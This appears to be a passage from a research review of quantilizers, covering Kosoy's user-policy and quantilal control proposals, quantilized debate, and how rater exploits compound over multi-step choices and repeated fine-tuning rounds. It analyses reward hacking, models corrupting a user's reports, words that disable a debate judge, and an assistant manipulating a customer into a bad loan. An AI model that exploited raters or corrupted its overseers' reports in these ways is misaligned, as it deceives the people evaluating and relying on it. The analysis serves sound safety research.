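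A limit of 10 nats allows a policy to always do something that the base policy does in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep responding to a student's remarks with silence. Their agents exploited an automatic score rather than a person, and the results come from six training runs, after the researchers discarded one for learning too little. The agents amplified a simple behaviour of the base policy that is unlike a human's, but the experiment doesn't test the claim that the best-rewarded behaviour is generally simple.

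Their proposed remedy is a "pessimistic" imitator, which keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any model assigns it. If three models put an action at 2%, 1% and zero, the imitator never takes it. These lowest probabilities can add up to less than one, and the imitator uses the remainder to ask a person for help. As long as the set includes an accurate model of the person, the imitator is no more likely than the person to take any given action. A quantilizer built on this imitator that treated asking for help as one more option would then take every other action at most 1/q times as often as the person does.

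Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version of this remedy, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on a simple collection of models where a catastrophe is possible. The remedy also does nothing to prevent exploits that people commonly use.

### Quantilizing from the user's own behaviour

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical guarantees for AI safety, proposes using the user's own behaviour as the base policy. She aims to satisfy what she calls the Hippocratic principle, which is that the AI should not be expected, by the user's own beliefs, to make things worse than if the user had carried on alone.

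In Kosoy's setting, the user and the AI share one set of actions. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* gives the example of a keyboard that the user can type on and the AI can operate through software. At each step, the AI either acts or hands control to the user. It learns what the user tends to do and, in Kosoy's related work, takes only actions it is fairly confident the user could take.

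While working on a task, the user regularly reports the probability of success and of failure by various future dates, assuming no further help. The AI samples short courses of action from its model of the user's behaviour. It then quantilizes them by the probability of success it expects the user to report at the end of each one.

The AI could raise this number by corrupting the user or the reporting channel. One commenter gave the example of a cannabis brownie, which makes the user more optimistic but less likely to succeed. The ε/q limit applies here too, where ε is the probability that the user would corrupt the report when acting alone.

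Kosoy gets an upper limit on ε from the user's forecast of failure. She counts corruption as a failure of the task, so its probability cannot exceed the user's probability of failing soon. Suppose the user expects a 90% chance of failing eventually but only a 0.1% chance of failing this week. A 0.1-quantilizer planning one week ahead then corrupts the report at most 1% of the time. If it planned the whole task, the limit would be useless, because most plans that seemed successful might be corrupt.

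This lets the user make a judgement instead of inspecting thousands of answers, but the judgement has to be accurate. People who don't realize how easily they are misled will forecast too little corruption, making the calculated limit too low. The AI can also choose only from what the user might plausibly do. Kosoy accepts this restriction in exchange for safety and presents quantilizing as proof that the principle is achievable, without claiming it is the best method.

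### Debate with a human judge

In AI safety via debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a human judge. Kosoy suggests quantilizing what the debaters say, with the judge's ruling as the rating and a distribution over possible contributions to a debate as the base policy. She worries that a very capable debater could find "Lovecraftian" words that stop the judge from reasoning at all.

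She lists three candidates for the base policy: a uniform distribution, one that favours the output of short, fast programs, and a model of human debaters. Almost all text drawn from a uniform distribution is gibberish, so q would have to be extremely small to produce a useful argument. The second candidate might make simple exploits, such as praising the judge, fairly common. Human debaters almost never say anything that stops a judge from reasoning, but they use ordinary rhetorical tricks all the time.

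To choose q, Kosoy would start with a value large enough to be safe and hold a debate about whether to lower it slightly. If the judge agreed, she would hold the next debate at the lower value, and she would stop the first time the judge refused. She argues that describing a good plan takes less optimization than finding words that disable a judge, so some range of q should be both useful and safe.

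A critic replied that tuning q leaves the harder problems unsolved, such as defining the base policy and handling debates that judges can't reliably assess. Kosoy answered that q is the hardest part to set, because the judge's ruling is well defined and there are concrete proposals for the base policy. Her answer works better for words that disable a judge than for ordinary persuasion. A well-defined ruling can still be wrong, and if human debaters often win with bad arguments, ε is high from the start.

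Kosoy relies on the opponent to counter ordinary persuasion. She assumes that a bad answer that survives the opponent's criticism is harder to produce than a good one. Wen and colleagues didn't test this assumption, because their model argued for its answer without an opponent.

*An AI alignment research agenda based on asymmetric debate* proposes combining debate with quantilizers that are slightly better than humans. In its small, early experiments with handwritten digits, debate recovered about 95% of the accuracy available from the true labels, compared with about 90% for consultancy, in which one system advises the judge unopposed. These figures measure accuracy rather than exploit rates, but even if debate halved a base policy's exploit rate from 10% to 5%, a 0.1-quantilizer could still exploit the judge half the time.

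*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* uses a more controlled design. A weak judge classifies an image from 4 of its 36 cells, and strong agents choose which cells to reveal. Debate and consultancy get the same selection budget, so a difference between them would come from the opponent rather than from weaker selection.

### Systems that far outthink their judges

A commenter on Kosoy's user-policy proposal argued that quantilizing fails when the AI is much more capable than the people judging it. The commenter thought chess programs are so much better than humans that people misunderstand many of the moves that both they and the program rate highly. A powerful AI with the goal of turning off the stars might likewise find many ordinary-looking actions that lead there without alarming anyone. Quantilizing would prevent bizarre actions as well as plans that depend on one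 tiny flaw, but the AI could still achieve its goal.

Kosoy replied that a quantilizer would be unlikely to bring about that outcome if the user would be very unlikely to do so alone. She added that her system ranks actions by what the user will report at the end of a short period, not by a long-term goal of its own. The commenter conceded the misunderstanding but noted that the proposal then relies heavily on those reports.

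Her reply is convincing as long as ε is the combined probability of all harmful courses of action under the base policy. A more intelligent selector can recognize more of the exploits among the base policy's answers, but it cannot raise their combined probability above ε/q. For example, if people would use an exploit in only one of every 100,000 answers, a 0.1-quantilizer would use one in at most one of every 10,000, even if it found a million new exploits.

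The objection holds when misjudged answers are individually rare but common in total. If there are 1,000 exploits and the base policy uses each once in 10,000 answers, they make up 10% of its output. A 0.1-quantilizer could then return only exploits, even though each one looks typical and a search for any particular one would rarely find it. This is most likely on subjects where people cannot tell good work from bad.

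The objection is also stronger when the base policy is far more capable than the inspectors, because they may miss most of its exploits and report a rate that is much too low. A developer can avoid this by using a base policy closer to human ability, though its answers will be weaker, or by giving the inspectors better tools before measuring ε.

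## Repeated decisions and repeated rounds of training

The probability cap limits a single choice. Many AI systems make long chains of choices, and developers train them in rounds, each starting from the result of the last. The caps multiply across the choices in a chain and across the rounds of training.

### Ten ordinary steps

Suppose a system quantilizes each of T steps, and the base policy's probabilities at each step depend on what has happened so far. Every action it takes is at most 1/q times as likely as under the base policy. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so

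Q(sequence) ≤ D(sequence)/q^T

With q = 0.1, a ten-step sequence can become at most ten billion times as likely, which happens if every step is rated above the threshold.

A sales assistant might talk a customer into an unsuitable loan over ten messages. Suppose that at each step the base policy would write the next of these messages one time in ten, and that raters score it above every alternative. If the customer goes along with it, the base policy would send all ten messages in one of every ten billion conversations, while a 0.1-quantilizer applied to each message would send them every time. A reviewer who checked the messages one by one would find only messages that are common under the base policy.

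Exploits can also make further exploits more likely, because language models tend to continue in the style of the preceding text. Suppose a base policy flatters the user in 1 in 1,000 first answers, but in 1 in 20 second answers if the first was flattering. Both answers are then flattering in 1 in 20,000 conversations. If a 0.1-quantilizer chooses each answer separately, that could rise to 1 in 200.

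Dividing the work into smaller steps makes the problem worse. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A system that kept only the best-rated half of the options at each of 300 tokens could make a particular answer 2^300 times as likely, a number with 91 digits. Quantilizing complete answers is much safer.

Over many decisions, a quantilizer can cause more than 1/q times the base policy's harm only if the decisions interact, either because some combination of them is harmful or because early decisions lead to situations where harm is more likely. If a chatbot answers 10,000 unrelated questions, for example, and its base policy exploits raters once in 1,000 answers, the base policy produces about 10 exploits and a 0.1-quantilizer at most about 100.

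### One choice over the whole plan

A developer can keep the cap at 1/q by quantilizing once, over complete plans. The system could draw 100 conversations, have each one rated as a whole, and pick one at random from the top ten. No conversation, however long, would then be more than ten times as likely as it would be without quantilizing. But somebody has to judge whole conversations, and the system has to simulate the customer's replies, since it can't hold the same conversation 100 times with a real person.

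Selecting whole plans also gives up most of the improvement. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, where an agent faces the same decision repeatedly. A simple case suggests why. Suppose the ratings in each game follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the games don't affect each other, and a plan's rating is the sum over all its games. The total for T games has a standard deviation of only √T, because high and low ratings partly cancel. A 0.1-quantilizer over whole plans therefore gains only 1.75/√T per game.

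| Games | Gain per game, one choice over whole plans | Gain per game, separate choices | Cap on a whole sequence, separate choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 1.75 | 10^10 |
| 100 | 0.18 | 1.75 | 10^100 |

Over 100 games, the system that selects whole plans does little better than the base policy. To perform as well as the system that makes ten separate choices, it would need a q of about 1 in 26 million. Its cap would still be several hundred times lower than the ten billion for separate choices, but nobody could draw and rate 26 million plans.

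Taylor considered the special case in which the games are independent and both the ratings and the harm add up across them. Choosing separately in each game is then both safe and effective, because each game's expected harm is at most 1/q times the base policy's, so the total expected harm is also at most 1/q times the base policy's total.

### Quantilal control

In 2018, Kosoy extended this special case to decisions that affect one another, and called the method quantilal control. Her setting is a finite Markov decision process, a standard model of planning. The world is in one of a finite number of states, and the probabilities of the next state are known and depend only on the current state and the agent's action. Each state has a known reward, and later rewards count for less.

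The true value of a state may be lower than its reward by an unknown penalty. The agent knows only that the penalty is never negative and that it averages at most k under the base policy. An adversary places the penalties where they do the most damage, as in Taylor's guarantee. Let Z_P(s) be the share of its time that policy P spends in state s, with later time counting for less. P can then count on a value of

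(average reward under P) − k × (largest value of Z_P(s)/Z_D(s))

This has the same form as Taylor's guarantee but uses time spent in states instead of the probabilities of answers. Suppose the base policy spends 2% of its time with confused customers, who give generous ratings, and a new policy spends 16%. The largest ratio is then at least 8, so if k is 0.05, the new policy's guarantee is at least 0.4 points below its average reward.

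The length of the plan no longer matters in itself. A policy can follow a 100-step path that the base policy would almost never take and still lose little, as long as the base policy often visits the states on that path. The agent can therefore improve every step without accepting the enormous cap in the table.

Kosoy proves that some policy with the best guarantee depends only on the current state and the time. If rewards are discounted by a fixed fraction at each step, the policy can ignore the time too. The same is true of ordinary optimal planning, except that the quantilal agent may have to randomize, while an ordinary optimal agent can always pick one fixed action in each state. The quantilal agent's guaranteed value is never worse than the base policy's average reward minus k. This value also changes continuously with the rewards and the discount rate, and approaches a limit as the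 agent gives more weight to the distant future, provided the base policy depends only on the current state.

There is generally no simple recipe like sampling from the top tenth, because the agent can't freely divide its time among the states. But a computer can find the best policy with linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a sum under linear constraints. The unknowns are the share of time spent on each action in each state, and a number m. The shares must fit the transition probabilities, and no state may receive more than m times its share under the base policy. The program maximizes the average reward minus k × m. Kosoy first gave a method that approximates the best policy as closely as desired in polynomial time, meaning that the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Kosoy's follow-up, *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (2018), gives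 a method for finding the exact policy, also in polynomial time.

This is an advance for small planning problems, but it helps much less with conversations. The penalty can depend only on the current state, so if the harm depends on everything said so far, each state has to record the whole conversation. With ten possible messages at each of ten turns, there are ten billion complete histories. The largest ratio would then be between the probabilities of whole sequences, and the agent would again be limited to the small gains of selecting whole plans.

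### When one mistake leads to another

Kosoy's method assumes that the penalty for a state does not depend on what happened earlier. Raters can still repeat a mistake. If they overrate every flattering answer by one point, ten such answers add up to a penalty of ten points, and the limit on the average covers all of them.

Shared mistakes can still concentrate the harm in one place. Suppose 100 companies each get 1,000 answers, and 1% of all the answers are exploits. Each company might get ten exploits, or one company whose raters have an unusual blind spot might get all 1,000. The average is the same in both cases, but in the second, a check of the other 99 companies would find no exploits.

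The assumption fails when one mistake changes the effect of the next. A rater who accepts an invented statistic in the first answer may use it to judge the fourth. A rater who has seen several good answers may stop checking. Months of slightly misleading advice in the same direction could also change a user's beliefs by more than the sum of the separate answers' effects. A developer could try to include the rater's beliefs in the state, but would then have to observe them and know how often the base policy produces those beliefs.

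### Three rounds of training

In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, developers draw many answers from a model, keep those with the highest ratings and train the model on them. Suppose they keep the top 10% of answers to each question, and the trained model reproduces that group exactly. If they repeat the procedure with the same ratings, they keep the top 10% of the top 10%, which is the top 1% of the original model's answers. After three rounds, the model is a 0.001-quantilizer.

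If 1 in 1,000 of the original answers was an exploit, and exploits always get the highest ratings, exploits make up 1% of answers after the first round, 10% after the second and all of them after the third. Yet no answer becomes more than ten times as likely in any single round.

Repeated training also lets developers select strongly with less computation. Three rounds can use a few dozen draws per question in each round, and the finished model then needs only one draw per answer instead of 1,000. The amount of computation required would no longer discourage developers from selecting too hard.

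Starting with rarer exploits only delays the problem. If the original model exploited raters once in a million answers, six rounds of keeping the top 10% of answers would be enough to fill its output with exploits. To limit the total increase in exploits to a factor of ten, developers would have to keep at least the top 46% of answers in each of three rounds, or the top 79% in each of ten.

One commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggested using this drift deliberately. Developers would ask a model for the work of a pretty good biologist and train it on its answers, so that the work it produced as "pretty good" gradually improved. The commenter didn't know whether this would be safer than asking for the work of the world's best biologist. Jermyn replied that gradual improvement might avoid a sudden switch from imitating people to imitating a deceptive AI, but he still found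 it plausible that a continuous path leads from an average human to a very dangerous model.

### Filtering and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning also selects repeatedly. In RLHF, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, each batch of answers comes from the model's current distribution, which earlier updates have moved towards high scores. PPO, a common algorithm for this, removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion, typically 20%, in one batch, but 38 such increases over successive batches would make a token about 1,000 times as likely.

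In filtering, the number of rounds and the fraction kept in each round limit how much an exploit can spread, at least in the ideal case. In reinforcement learning, an answer gains more the further its rating is above the others, so a greatly overrated exploit can spread much faster.

The KL penalty limits this if developers always measure it from the same starting model. Once the penalty balances the gain in ratings, further updates stop making exploits more common. Developers lose this protection if they start a new run and measure the penalty from the latest model. Two successive ideal runs of this kind, each with penalty strength β, have the same result as one run with β/2. In the earlier example with ratings of 5 and 10, a run with β = 1 raised exploits to 13% of answers. A second run starting from that result would raise them to 96%.

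*SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023) compared repeated filtering with reinforcement learning on language models of about seven billion parameters. The filtering method draws a batch of answers, for example 16, trains the model for one step on the best of them, and repeats with the updated model. If each round made the model match the best-of-16 distribution exactly, three rounds would equal best-of-4,096 from the original model, but a single training step moves the model only part of the way to that distribution.

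Both methods, when they started from a model trained to follow instructions, achieved higher reward-model scores on new questions than a single best-of-16 selection. Across a range of training settings, 85.4% of the filtering runs raised the reward, compared with 15.0% of the reinforcement learning runs. Since filtering raises the reward so reliably, it would presumably amplify rater exploits reliably too, though the experiment didn't measure that.

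Mukobi and colleagues also used a KL penalty and found that it greatly reduced reward hacking, which they measured by how similar the model's outputs were. But their formula averages over the original model's answers, whereas the usual penalty averages over the new model's, so theirs mainly penalizes the loss of ordinary answers. This makes it hard for exploits to replace all the ordinary answers, but the penalty barely depends on how rare the exploits were at the start. If a model went from one exploit in a million answers to one in two, the divergence would be only 0.69 nats by this measure, compared with 6.2 by the usual one.

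### What new ratings can restore

New ratings help when the errors in the old ones were random. Suppose a poor answer has a 2% chance of reaching the top tenth in each round, and the rating errors in different rounds are unrelated. Poor answers then become a fifth as common in each round, but a systematic exploit that always reaches the top tenth becomes ten times as common.

New judgements also improve the reward model, because the answers that fooled it are now common enough for raters to see and correct. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested this by alternating between training a reward model and training a language model. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round as the reward models came closer to the true reward, although the improvement levelled off after three rounds. This is compatible with the arithmetic of repeated filtering, which assumes that ratings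 stay fixed, because here the reward model was retrained each round. The experiment used another reward model as the true reward, so it didn't test mistakes that human raters keep making.

Fresh raters can catch exploits that fooled the previous ones, but they have to catch nearly all of them. If half of the surviving exploits also fool each new panel, the share of exploits in the three-round example rises from 0.1% to 1%, then 5%, then 25%. The share stops growing only if at most a fraction q of the surviving exploits fool each new panel, so at q = 0.1 the panel has to catch at least 90% of them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* sensibly recommends testing finished systems against human judgements held back from training, but judgements from similar raters would miss the same exploits.

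Developers can restore the cap by keeping the improved reward model, discarding the trained language model and selecting again from the original base policy. Exploits then make up at most 1% of the answers in the example, however many rounds came before. In the 2025 experiment, restarting from the base policy was the most robust approach, though it left less room for improvement. If developers use the latest model as the base policy, they have to measure its exploit rate again. A rate of 1% after one round, for example, would allow up to 10% after the next.

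Evidence on how exploits grow over repeated rounds is still limited. In a 2024 study, Williams and colleagues saw harmful behaviour emerge within a few rounds of training on simulated users' feedback. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tracked how often a model fools live raters as it goes through repeated filtering.

### Human-looking steps towards another goal

Many mild selections can also add up to the determined pursuit of a goal. In a discussion of Kosoy's research programme, one commenter considered quantilization safe when it amounts to a slightly lucky imitation of a human, but thought that selecting too strongly could produce an unaligned intelligence that picks human-like behaviours to serve its own purposes. The commenter thought this might not take much selection if the system repeatedly quantilized single steps rather than choosing one long-term policy.

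The number of bits supports this worry. A hundred choices by a 0.1-quantilizer add about 330 bits of selection, compared with 3.3 for one choice, which is plenty to specify a dangerous plan. But the choices would produce such a plan only if they favoured the same distant goal. If raters judge each step only by its immediate quality, the steps may not move towards any particular goal. The danger is greater when the system ranks each step by its own prediction of the final outcome.

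According to the commenter, Kosoy replied that her proposal avoids the problem because it relies on the user, who regularly forecasts success, as an "oracle for expected utility". Each forecast also gives a new limit on the exploit rate, so an honest and perceptive user would notice if earlier steps had led to a dangerous situation.

Small risks still add up under her proposal. If the user's forecasts limit the chance of corruption to 0.1% each week, a 0.1-quantilizer may raise it to 1%. Over 50 weeks, the quantilizer's risk comes to about 40%, compared with about 5% for the user alone. This is serious, but far smaller than the risk allowed by the bound for a whole sequence, which permits an increase by a factor of up to 10^50.

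### Revising the rating standard

Abram Demski's *Recursive Quantilizers II* also applies selection to the rating standard. People supply the first standard and the first trusted distribution over question-answering systems, and a quantilizer selects from that distribution. Two of the selected systems then supply the next standard and the next trusted distribution, and the process repeats until another round changes nothing. Demski admits that the limit on catastrophe risk seems to weaken every round until no limit remains. He hopes that better standards will detect more dangers, and suggests requiring each round to halve the risk. At q = 0.1, selection can multiply the risk by ten, so each revision might have to make catastrophes twenty times rarer before selection to halve the risk overall. The systems from earlier rounds would also have to estimate that risk, and one bad estimate could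 itself be catastrophic.
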